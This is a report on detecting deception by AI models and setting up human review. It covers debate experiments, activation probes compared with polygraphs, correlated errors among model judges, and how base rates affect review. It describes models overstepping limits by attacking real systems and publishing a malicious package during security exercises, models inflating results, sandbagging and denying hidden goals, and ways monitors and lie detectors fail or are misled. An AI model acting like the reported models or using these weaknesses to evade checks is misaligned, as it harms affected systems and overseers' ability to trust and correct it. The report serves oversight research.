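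Records also don't show whether a misleading report was a lie. Owen and Bye can't say how much the inflated results were due to deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Fable 5's remark about fishing is good evidence that it knew what the reruns were for. It is weaker evidence that the model meant to hide the reruns, since it mentioned some of them.

### What a transcript shows about concealment

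Anthropic faced the same difficulty with much more serious behaviour. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Each model had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside computers installed it.

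The investigators found no attempt by any of the models to hide evidence of its actions. Transcripts are well suited to checking this, because wiping a log or disguising an upload would itself be an action in the transcript. The finding covers only these four cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute.

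Establishing what the models had believed was much harder. In July, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated, as they had often written in their chains of thought. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements.

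The investigators reran Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript, with the evidence altered. At one point, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it kept taking actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. It gave up its original route for uploading the package only when a message stated outright that it had reached a live computer on the public internet. The investigators also interrupted the transcript to ask the model whether its actions could do real harm. It acknowledged that they could in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the investigators described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read.

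Anthropic concluded that the model's reading of the evidence was biased, but found no sign that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Some of its answers to follow-up questions contradicted each other, so they can't all have been honest reports of what it believed. Under the definition of a lie used here, these contradictions are grounds for suspicion but not proof, because nobody knows which answers matched the model's internal representation.

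A record is also useless if nobody reads the relevant part. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. It later widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as serious. No team of people could read 9.2 million transcripts, so at this scale one model has to check another, and the checker can be fooled too. When Anthropic ran some of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, those that read chains of thought missed the incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated.

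### Why agreement between copies is weak evidence

If two people who have had no chance to confer both put a restaurant's kitchen door in the same place, they have probably both been there, because two people making up an answer would seldom choose the same wrong place. Agreement between two copies of a model is weaker evidence, even if they haven't conferred. They share the same weights, so they can give the same wrong answer, like witnesses who have read the same mistaken newspaper report.

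Different models can share mistakes as well. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If there were three wrong options, two models picking among them at random would match only a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them.

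Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim:

share accepted by both = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept about 5 false claims in 1,000. With a correlation of 0.3, both will accept about 25. If the first model makes every mistake the second one makes, both will accept 50, and the first model adds no protection. A reviewer who knows only the two models' accuracy can't tell which case applies.

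Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five sets of claims. When the models answered in text, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average. For the worst pairs, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

Choosing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. In tests that took each model's verdict from its internal states instead of its text, mixing families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose from 8.4% to 8.9% when the internal states were read another way. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the models' accuracy matters more than who made them. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, as well as among models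 with the same developer or underlying design. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

This overlap limits what a panel can add. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent judges. By the usual formula for averaging correlated measurements, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent judges.

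A reviewer can detect some errors that two models share without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their text answers. It can't expose the rest, in which both models accept the false claim and consistently reject the true one. A competent liar would answer the same way, so the check is better at finding confusion than lies.

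These figures all concern errors and may not hold for lies. Copies of a model share any training that taught it to lie, but a model from another developer may not have had that training. This is why researchers could use an uncensored model to check the answers of censored Chinese models. Using models from different developers could therefore help more against a lie that only one developer's models tell than against a misconception that all the models learned from the same text.

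Copies of a model can still be useful checks if they see different information from the original. Anthropic's investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in 1% of its actions. In 72% it attributed the evidence to the simulation, and in the rest it ignored the question. Some of the gap arose because the copies were asked directly, but that doesn't explain why the original so often gave the opposite answer. The copies had the same training but no existing plan to justify. A reviewer who wants a second opinion from a copy should therefore give it the raw evidence without the first model's explanation, since that explanation misled Anthropic's monitors.

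### Putting two models on opposite sides

A second copy has no particular reason to look for faults. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed creating such a reason by having two AI systems debate. Each defends a different answer, and a judge who knows less than either decides who is right. The proposal rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and nobody replies.

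Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer difficult questions about a text. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see the text and the judge couldn't, and Akbir Khan and colleagues found the same in 2024 with stronger models. But part of debate's advantage may come from the debaters quoting passages the judge hasn't read. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues removed the hidden text, debate gave AI judges little advantage over answering the question themselves.

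*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with people, involving 507 judges across five experiments. The questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements, read an exchange in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of them, and then chose again. The researchers selected judges so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the subject.

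| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate produced a statistically significant gain, and consultancy produced none. But the judges began well below 50%, so they could have gained nearly nine of the 16 points by guessing at random the second time. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, in which case their true accuracy after the debate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%. The experiment is good evidence that debate moved people away from wrong answers, but not that it made them better than chance. Their 57.6% accuracy after the debate is close to what the average judge of human lies would score when choosing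 between a liar and an honest speaker, though that judge wouldn't have had a mistaken belief to overcome.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that what people learned carried over to related questions, but the evidence is weak. The score on the related questions was 58.4%, which did not differ significantly from chance (p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests). It was close to the score on the original questions, but the true difference could have been as much as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other.

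### Panels of people and panels of models

Voting gave the highest scores in the study. Carro and colleagues grouped answers they had already collected and counted the votes, without recruiting new judges, so the result doesn't independently confirm that debate works. The scores are about what one would expect if people make different mistakes. Three judges who are each right 61% of the time, with unrelated errors, will reach the right majority about 66% of the time. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

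People's confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy than it is when they judge human lies. Among people who had read a debate, those at least 85% sure of their answer were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. This may be because people can partly evaluate an argument about facts, while a stranger's manner gives them very little to evaluate.

With AI judges, the results depended on the model. When the researchers planted no beliefs in the judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models probably knew most of these facts already.

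Adding more AI judges didn't reliably help either. In the panel experiments, the researchers instructed about half of the judges to start from a false belief. Expanding a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference, and forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers 16.5% of the time and wrong answers 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong answers 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the benefit may not have come from mixing models.

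### When does an opponent help?

An opponent is most useful when it can point to something the judge can check. Suppose a model writes a program that sorts customers by age and claims the program always works. If a critic replies that the code looks careless, the judge has to decide whom to believe. But if the critic says the program crashes when two customers have the same age, she can test that herself, so she doesn't have to trust the critic or worry about its motives.

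Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with programming problems and logic puzzles whose correct answers they knew. One model proposed and defended a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. For comparison, the same judge also heard the proposer alone. The researchers scored the judge in a way that counts right and wrong solutions equally, and recorded how often its correct verdicts came from working through the problem itself:

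| Debater and judge | Change in the judge's score with a critic | Judge checked for itself, no critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

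In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge treated its objections as claims to test. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of checking it. Because these two differences appeared together, five pairs aren't enough to show which one matters more.

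Most of the benefit came from rejecting bad work. In the successful pairs, the judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right ones as before. Suspicion alone would have made them reject more of both, just as it makes people disbelieve more truths as well as more lies. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first objection made no measurable difference. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent proposer didn't produce the same gain, so the improvement didn't come simply from giving judges more text.

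The critics in Elasky and colleagues' study could agree with a solution they thought was right, whereas in Carro and colleagues' debates one side always had to defend a false statement. Elasky and colleagues' design is therefore closer to ordinary reviewing, but it is a weaker test of what happens when a debater wants to deceive. Neither team trained its debaters to win. Carro and colleagues cite one recent study in which debate training reduced models' gaming of their rewards, and another in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

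### Arguments too long to check

A dishonest debater might hide a mistake in one step of a 1,000-step argument in which every step looks reasonable. Its opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the faulty step. If the opponent admits this, the judge can't tell who is right, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. Checking ten steps at random would find the mistake only 1% of the time. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it undermines the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

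In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate intended to avoid this problem. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then choose an estimate to dispute, and the process repeats with that smaller claim. The estimator doesn't have to locate the mistake, because it can express doubt by giving many steps slightly lower probabilities. If it gives each of 1,000 independent steps a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right.

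Their proof that an honest prover can win assumes that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. The 1,000-step argument is far from meeting this condition, since raising the estimate for each step from 99.9% to 99.99% would raise the probability of the whole argument from 37% to 90%. An honest prover would therefore have to find an argument for its claim that is less sensitive to such changes, and there may not always be one.

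For some work, the judge can avoid the problem by testing the result. A program that crashes on an input is faulty, even if nobody can say which line causes the crash. Elasky and colleagues think the obfuscation objection doesn't directly apply to their short exchanges, and they chose tasks with answers a computer could verify. They hope critics will also help with research plans and experimental designs, where a hidden assumption can ruin the work and no quick test would reveal it, but they haven't tried this yet.

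## Can detectors that read a model's internal states do better?

Detectors that read a model's internal states often separate lies from honest answers much better than people do, but they can fail badly on lies that differ from those they were trained on. They would be most useful where a reviewer cannot check a log or quickly test the result. People have tried something similar on one another with the polygraph for about a century.

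### What a polygraph measures

A polygraph records bodily responses such as breathing, heart rate and the skin's electrical conductance while an examiner asks questions. The most common format is the comparison question test. According to *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field*, the examiner might ask whether the suspect robbed a shop last night and whether she has ever taken something that didn't belong to her. A guilty person should react more strongly to the question about the robbery, and an innocent person to the one about taking things.

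However, these responses show arousal, which has causes other than lying. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, points out that fear of being disbelieved and anxiety about the test produce the same responses. Honest people whom others already believe guilty may therefore react as liars do.

The review concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident detect lies "well above chance, though well below perfection". It measured accuracy as the chance that a test rates a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person. Researchers who test AI lie detectors use the same measure, called AUROC, which this report calls the ranking score. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect test scores 1, and the average person judging strangers scores about 0.57. The National Research Council found a median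 of 0.86 in 52 sets of laboratory results and 0.89 in seven sets from real cases. If half the people tested are lying, and the test's ratings of liars and of honest people follow bell curves of equal width, a ranking score of 0.86 means that about 78% of verdicts are correct.

These figures are probably too high. In real cases, researchers often rely on confessions to establish who lied, but a failed test can lead an examiner to press for a confession, so a liar who passes and never confesses may not enter the data. A later review, *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), found that the research had improved little and that the 2003 conclusions still stood.

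The concealed information test uses the same equipment to look for recognition instead of lying. *Face and Voice as Social Stimuli Enhance Differential Physiological Responding* gives the example of an envelope stolen from an office. The examiner shows the suspect pictures of a pencil sharpener, an envelope, a highlighter, a stapler and a roll of tape, and asks whether each is the stolen object. The thief should react most to the envelope. An innocent person, however nervous, has no reason to react more to the envelope than to the other objects, so she has a one-in-five chance of reacting most to it. With five such questions, her chance of reacting most to the right picture on four or more is about 0.7%.

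The concealed information test has a sounder rationale than comparison questions, but it works only if the examiner knows a detail that innocent people don't. In the psychologist David Lykken's first study of the test, described in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, it identified 88% of the people who had committed a mock crime and flagged no innocent ones. Across the laboratory studies in the 2003 review, its median ranking score was 0.88, compared with 0.85 for comparison questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

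### How an activation probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers. An activation probe turns one of these lists into a single score:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here h₁ to hₙ are the numbers from the model, and w₁ to wₙ are weights that the researchers fit so that lies score high and honest answers score low. To build one such probe, Cooney and colleagues followed these steps:

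1. They paired the opening words of factual statements with an instruction either to be honest or to deceive.
2. They recorded the model's internal numbers at one layer for the last few tokens of each text.
3. They fitted the weights that best separated the two instructions.
4. To score a new answer, they averaged the probe's scores over all its tokens.
5. They ran the probe on ordinary answers to everyday requests and set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of them.

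A probe can rank lies well and still miss most of them at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on records of AI agents that had falsified something. The probe's ranking score was 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral steps, but only 18.9% when the threshold flagged 1%.

An error in setting the threshold can also make a probe look better than it is. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each answer. After they corrected this, the detection rate in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

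### From prompted lying to trained lying

Cooney and colleagues' own study, published in June 2026, compared four detectors on 31 open-weight models. To test prompted lying, they asked each model trivia questions it could answer correctly, adding one of 64 prompts that encouraged lying or one of 64 that encouraged honesty. To test trained lying, they built 13 models with hidden behaviours. One, for example, treated its user as a woman. It used feminine endings when asked to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

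The table shows median balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lying | Trained lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probe | Internal states during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Internal state as the model replies to that question | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
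| Reasoning judge | Chain of thought and answer | about 0.95 | 0.82 |

All four detectors tended to be more accurate on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie. The answer probe and the unrelated questions were no better at detecting lies from models trained to lie than people are at detecting lies from other people.

Part of the drop came from the thresholds. On trained lying, both probes still had a ranking score of 0.75, so they could still partly separate lies from honest answers. But a threshold suited to everyday requests worked poorly for questions about hidden behaviour. A developer could move the threshold, but only if she had answers to such questions that she already knew were honest.

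The lies were also of a different kind. When Cooney and colleagues only instructed an ordinary model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, the answer probe and the unrelated questions already performed close to chance. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so training the model seems to have caused that probe's later drop.

The judge's 0.82 overstates how well it detects lies because of how the researchers chose them. They needed evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said, so they discarded any answer whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the belief. The judge then read the same chains of thought. It would have much less evidence if a model lied without writing down what it believed. On prompted lying, the judge scored only 0.53 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.52 with Gemma 2 9B, older models that don't write out their reasoning before answering.

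### Do more training examples help?

A larger and more varied set of examples seems to make probes much better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) started with 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a false statement. Most of the false statements contradict something earlier in the transcript, such as the output of a program, so the researchers could label them without studying any particular model's beliefs. They also built probes that combine information from several layers and many tokens. After an answer, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores when the reply is "Yes" and when it is "No".

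They tried these probes on SHADE-Arena, the test of hidden sabotage that Xu and colleagues also gave to human raters. The best probe had a ranking score of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best AI monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was wider at a strict threshold that allowed only 1% false alarms. There, one probe's detection rate for steps after the sabotage began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor based on Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model. That probe also cost far less to run.

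The tests on trained lying bear more directly on Cooney and colleagues' results, because they used seven of the same hidden behaviours and one new one. The ranking score was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with beliefs about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately underperformed at maths. The median was 0.91, well above the earlier probes' 0.75. In one comparison, two models denied having a particular goal, but only one of them was lying. The probe caught 94% of the false denials and flagged 3% of the true ones, although nothing in the visible text distinguished them.

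This is strong evidence that the earlier probes could be improved, but weaker evidence that detectors need to read internal states. The researchers also tried a simpler method, which asks the model whether it lied and compares how likely it is to admit it with how likely it is to deny it. That method also had a median ranking score of 0.91. The probes did better at catching sabotage by agents that had been told to misbehave.

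One of the eight models had learned to recommend a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to deny doing so. The probe detected these denials almost perfectly when the model's instructions described the user as a business customer, but it caught only 2% of them when the instructions described the user as being on the free plan. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when serving free-plan users. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials as lies, but an auditor who tested only the free plan would have missed the model's goal.

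Other recent results are less encouraging. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested six detectors on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by four open-weight models. When they set each threshold to flag 1% of honest answers, no detector caught more than 47% of the lies from any model.

### What else could a probe be picking up?

A probe learns whatever separates its examples, which may not be honesty. In one part of Liars' Bench, models deny knowing answers to hazardous questions that they have shown they can answer. In 125 of Llama 3.3 70B's 139 lies, the model denied knowing the answer. Al Zami and colleagues calculated that flagging every denial, without looking inside the model, would give a ranking score of 0.916.

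They therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." On Llama, several of their detectors did no better on this comparison than randomly chosen weights. A detector built to tell known from unknown questions separated the lies from the honest answers on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third.

Probes can also mistake disobedience for lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. They compared the probes' scores for "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Seven of eight probes from earlier research usually rated the wrong answer as more honest. The eighth passed this test but had other faults, including rating honest answers as lies in most of the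 comparisons described next.

The same researchers collected 8,916 answers from models speaking either as themselves or as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Six of the eight probes seemed to detect the false answers well, with ranking scores between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, so the instructions alone were enough to tell true answers from false ones. When the researchers put both true and false answers after that instruction, the score of Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33, and the score of one of Goldowsky-Dill's probes fell from 0.86 to 0.44.

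In the role-play tests, von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Under the stricter definition used here, a model playing a flat-earther may not be lying, so a probe that fails to flag it isn't necessarily wrong. The bracket test doesn't have this problem, so it is clearer evidence that a probe can follow the wrong signal.

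Better training examples can remove a known confusion. The researchers trained a new probe on examples that included cases where the model was instructed to answer falsely, so that obeying no longer coincided with telling the truth. The probe scored 0.976 on the characters and made no mistakes on the tests of confusion. But they had designed it to pass those tests, and they expect it to have other, undiscovered weaknesses.

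### Looking for recognition instead

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapted the concealed information test to models that may be hiding what they know. The method starts with multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question, it compares the model's internal state at the right option with the average of its states at the wrong ones. The typical difference across questions gives a direction that indicates recognition. On a new question, the option that scores highest along this direction is the one the model seems to recognise as correct, even if it gives a different answer.

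Across eight models told to answer falsely, the method identified the correct option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions outside the models' knowledge, it did so 28% to 40% of the time. It also identified 85% of the answers concealed by a model trained to underperform. When developers had used training to remove the knowledge, accuracy fell to about the level for unknown questions. The method can therefore help distinguish a model that is withholding an answer from one that lacks the knowledge, which the model's output alone doesn't reveal.

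One advantage over the human version is that the investigator doesn't need to know the right answer to the new question. But recognition alone doesn't show that the model lied, so the method also needs a comparison with what the model said. Dingeto tested it on factual questions, not on agents' accounts of their own work. A model trained specifically to defeat the method could do so.

### How do researchers know which answers were lies?

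To test a lie detector, researchers must already know which answers were lies, and with a model this is hard because its beliefs are difficult to verify. Polygraph examiners can at least assume that a suspect knows whether she committed the crime.

Wrong labels can make a good detector look bad. Liars' Bench includes multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, and labels an answer a lie if the model usually answers correctly but gets the question wrong under pressure. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, and it disagreed with the key for 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. The checking model may have been wrong too, but spot checks by hand found a similar error rate in the question set. If a third of the answers labelled as lies were honest, a perfect detector would seem to miss a third of the lies.

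Labels can also be wrong when the situation changes what the model believes. In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint that pointed to a different answer. If the model switched, they counted the new answer as a lie. That inference is reasonable, but the hint may have persuaded some of the models.

Uncertainty about what a model believes also makes a detector's failures hard to interpret. The probe's worst result in *Telling FIBS* was for the model that underperformed at maths and denied it. The researchers argue that the model didn't necessarily believe it was underperforming at the time. As evidence, they report that the probe's ranking score rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. They may well be right, but researchers could explain almost any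 missed lie this way. Without independent evidence of what the model believed, they can't tell whether the detector failed or the model was sincere.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. One is to rely on the chain of thought, which they think is sound for current models but perhaps not for future ones. Another is to train a detector on simple lies and hope it also works on calculated ones. Such generalization often works in machine learning, but testing it requires confirmed examples of calculated deception, which researchers lack. A model trained to give wrong answers automatically might have little in common internally with one that plans to mislead its developers.

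Cooney and colleagues add that a capable model might recognise a test of lie detectors and lie more obviously there than in ordinary use. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% assurance that it has no hidden goal. They think detectors are more likely to be able to contribute to an audit that also uses other evidence.

### Training a model with a detector

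Developers could also use a lie detector while training a model. *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025) explains that this can produce either honesty or evasion. A larger study, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, July 2026), looked at how the outcome changes with model size. In this study, the detector chose which answers a careful, expensive rater would check, and a cheaper rater, whom a convincing lie could fool, handled the rest.

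With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, 34% of the smallest model's answers after training were lies that the detector missed. For the largest model, about 400 times the size, it was still 14%, or one answer in seven. The trend is encouraging, but the researchers had only one run of the largest model and studied only lies that someone could identify from the conversation.

False alarms were the main practical difficulty. When the detector had trained on one dataset and the model was training on another, the detector flagged over 30% of honest answers from one family of models, even at a setting that caught only 90% of lies. A developer would need labelled lies from the kind of work the model will do, which again requires knowing which answers are lies.

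### How far does the polygraph comparison go?

Probes share the polygraph's basic weakness. Both measure something that tends to accompany lying but can also occur without it, such as fear in a suspect or disobedience in a model. The National Research Council warned that medical tests seldom do as well in general use as in their first evaluations, which use clear-cut cases. The same warning applies to polygraphs and to probes, whose clear-cut cases are prompted lies about trivia.

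But this comparison understates how much probes can improve. The National Research Council expected only modest gains from refining the polygraph, because better equipment can't stop honest people from being afraid. A researcher who finds that a probe responds to obedience can change the training examples and retrain it. She can also alter a signal inside the model to test whether it affects the model's answers. When Dingeto strengthened the recognition signal at a wrong option, the model chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random changes of the same size. This doesn't prove that the signal is a belief, but a polygraph examiner has no similar way to test what a raised heart rate means.

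In other respects, probes are more limited than the comparison suggests. An examiner can use the same equipment and questions on a new suspect, but a probe's weights fit the internal states of only one model. Cooney and colleagues had to train a separate set of detectors for every model they tested, including each of the 13 they had trained to lie.

The polygraph can also be useful without being accurate, because people believe it works. The National Research Council thought this belief probably deters some misconduct and prompts some admissions. None of these studies shows that a model behaves more honestly because it believes a probe is monitoring it, so for now the case for using probes has to rest on their accuracy.

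## How should human review of AI outputs be set up?

Even a good lie detector will be wrong about most of the outputs it flags if lies are rare enough. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 outputs are deceptive:

| Check | Lies flagged | Honest outputs flagged | Total flagged | Share of flags that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided person (flags 47% of lies and 39% of honest outputs) | 47 | 3,861 | 3,908 | 1.2% |
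| Invented check (80% and 5%) | 80 | 495 | 575 | 14% |
| Activation probe (73% and 1%) | 73 | 99 | 172 | 42% |

The unaided person's rates are the averages for people judging strangers. The probe's rates are the corrected figures for Goldowsky-Dill's probe in a role-playing test. The calculation assumes that these experimental rates also hold for these outputs and don't change when lies are rare.

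A flag from the unaided person means almost nothing, since 1% of outputs picked at random would be lies anyway. How much a flag means depends on how much more often the check flags lies than honest outputs:

lies per honest output among the flags = (lies ÷ honest outputs) × (share of lies flagged ÷ share of honest outputs flagged)

For the probe, this gives (100 ÷ 9,900) × (73 ÷ 1) = 0.74, or 74 lies for every 100 honest outputs it flags. Halving the false alarms would make 60% of its flags correct, while catching every lie would make only 50% correct. False alarms can also become more common on unfamiliar material. One detector flagged 30% of honest outputs on a dataset it hadn't trained on. If the probe did the same, only 2.4% of its flags would be lies.

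The National Research Council did a similar calculation for screening government employees. It imagined 10,000 employees, including ten spies, and a polygraph with a ranking score of 0.90, higher than it expected from real tests. With a threshold that catches eight of the spies, 1,606 people fail the test. With a threshold that fails only 41 people, eight of the ten spies pass. The same polygraph would be far more useful on 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, because between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold.

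The council therefore advised agencies that use the polygraph for screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors can screen patients with an imperfect test because a more accurate one can follow, but the polygraph has no such follow-up. Reviewers of AI outputs often have one, because they can open the log or run the program. If this takes ten minutes per output, checking the 575 flags in the middle row takes about 96 hours, while checking all 10,000 outputs takes nearly 1,700. But checking only the flags misses the 20 lies that weren't flagged. The council also warned that too much confidence in a screening test can lead people to relax their other precautions.

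### Do people miss more lies when lies are rare?

People looking for something in an image are more likely to miss it if it seldom appears. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested this in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that people missed targets about four times as often when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%.

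Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones to the regular workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 test cases, half of which showed cancer, in one session. They knew they were in a study, and they missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in the clinic.

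The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20%, compared with 27% in the test session), though that difference could be due to chance. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the test session. So when cancers were rare, the radiologists seem to have been less ready to report one and somewhat worse at recognising one. But the clinic and the test session differed in other ways, and 50 cancers are too few for a precise comparison.

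People miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This could matter for AI review because deceptive outputs may be fairly common overall while each kind is very rare.

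Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that people get used to answering quickly and often correct their mistakes if allowed to. But Chen and Howe point out that allowing corrections doesn't solve the problem in difficult searches. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses to lapses of attention.

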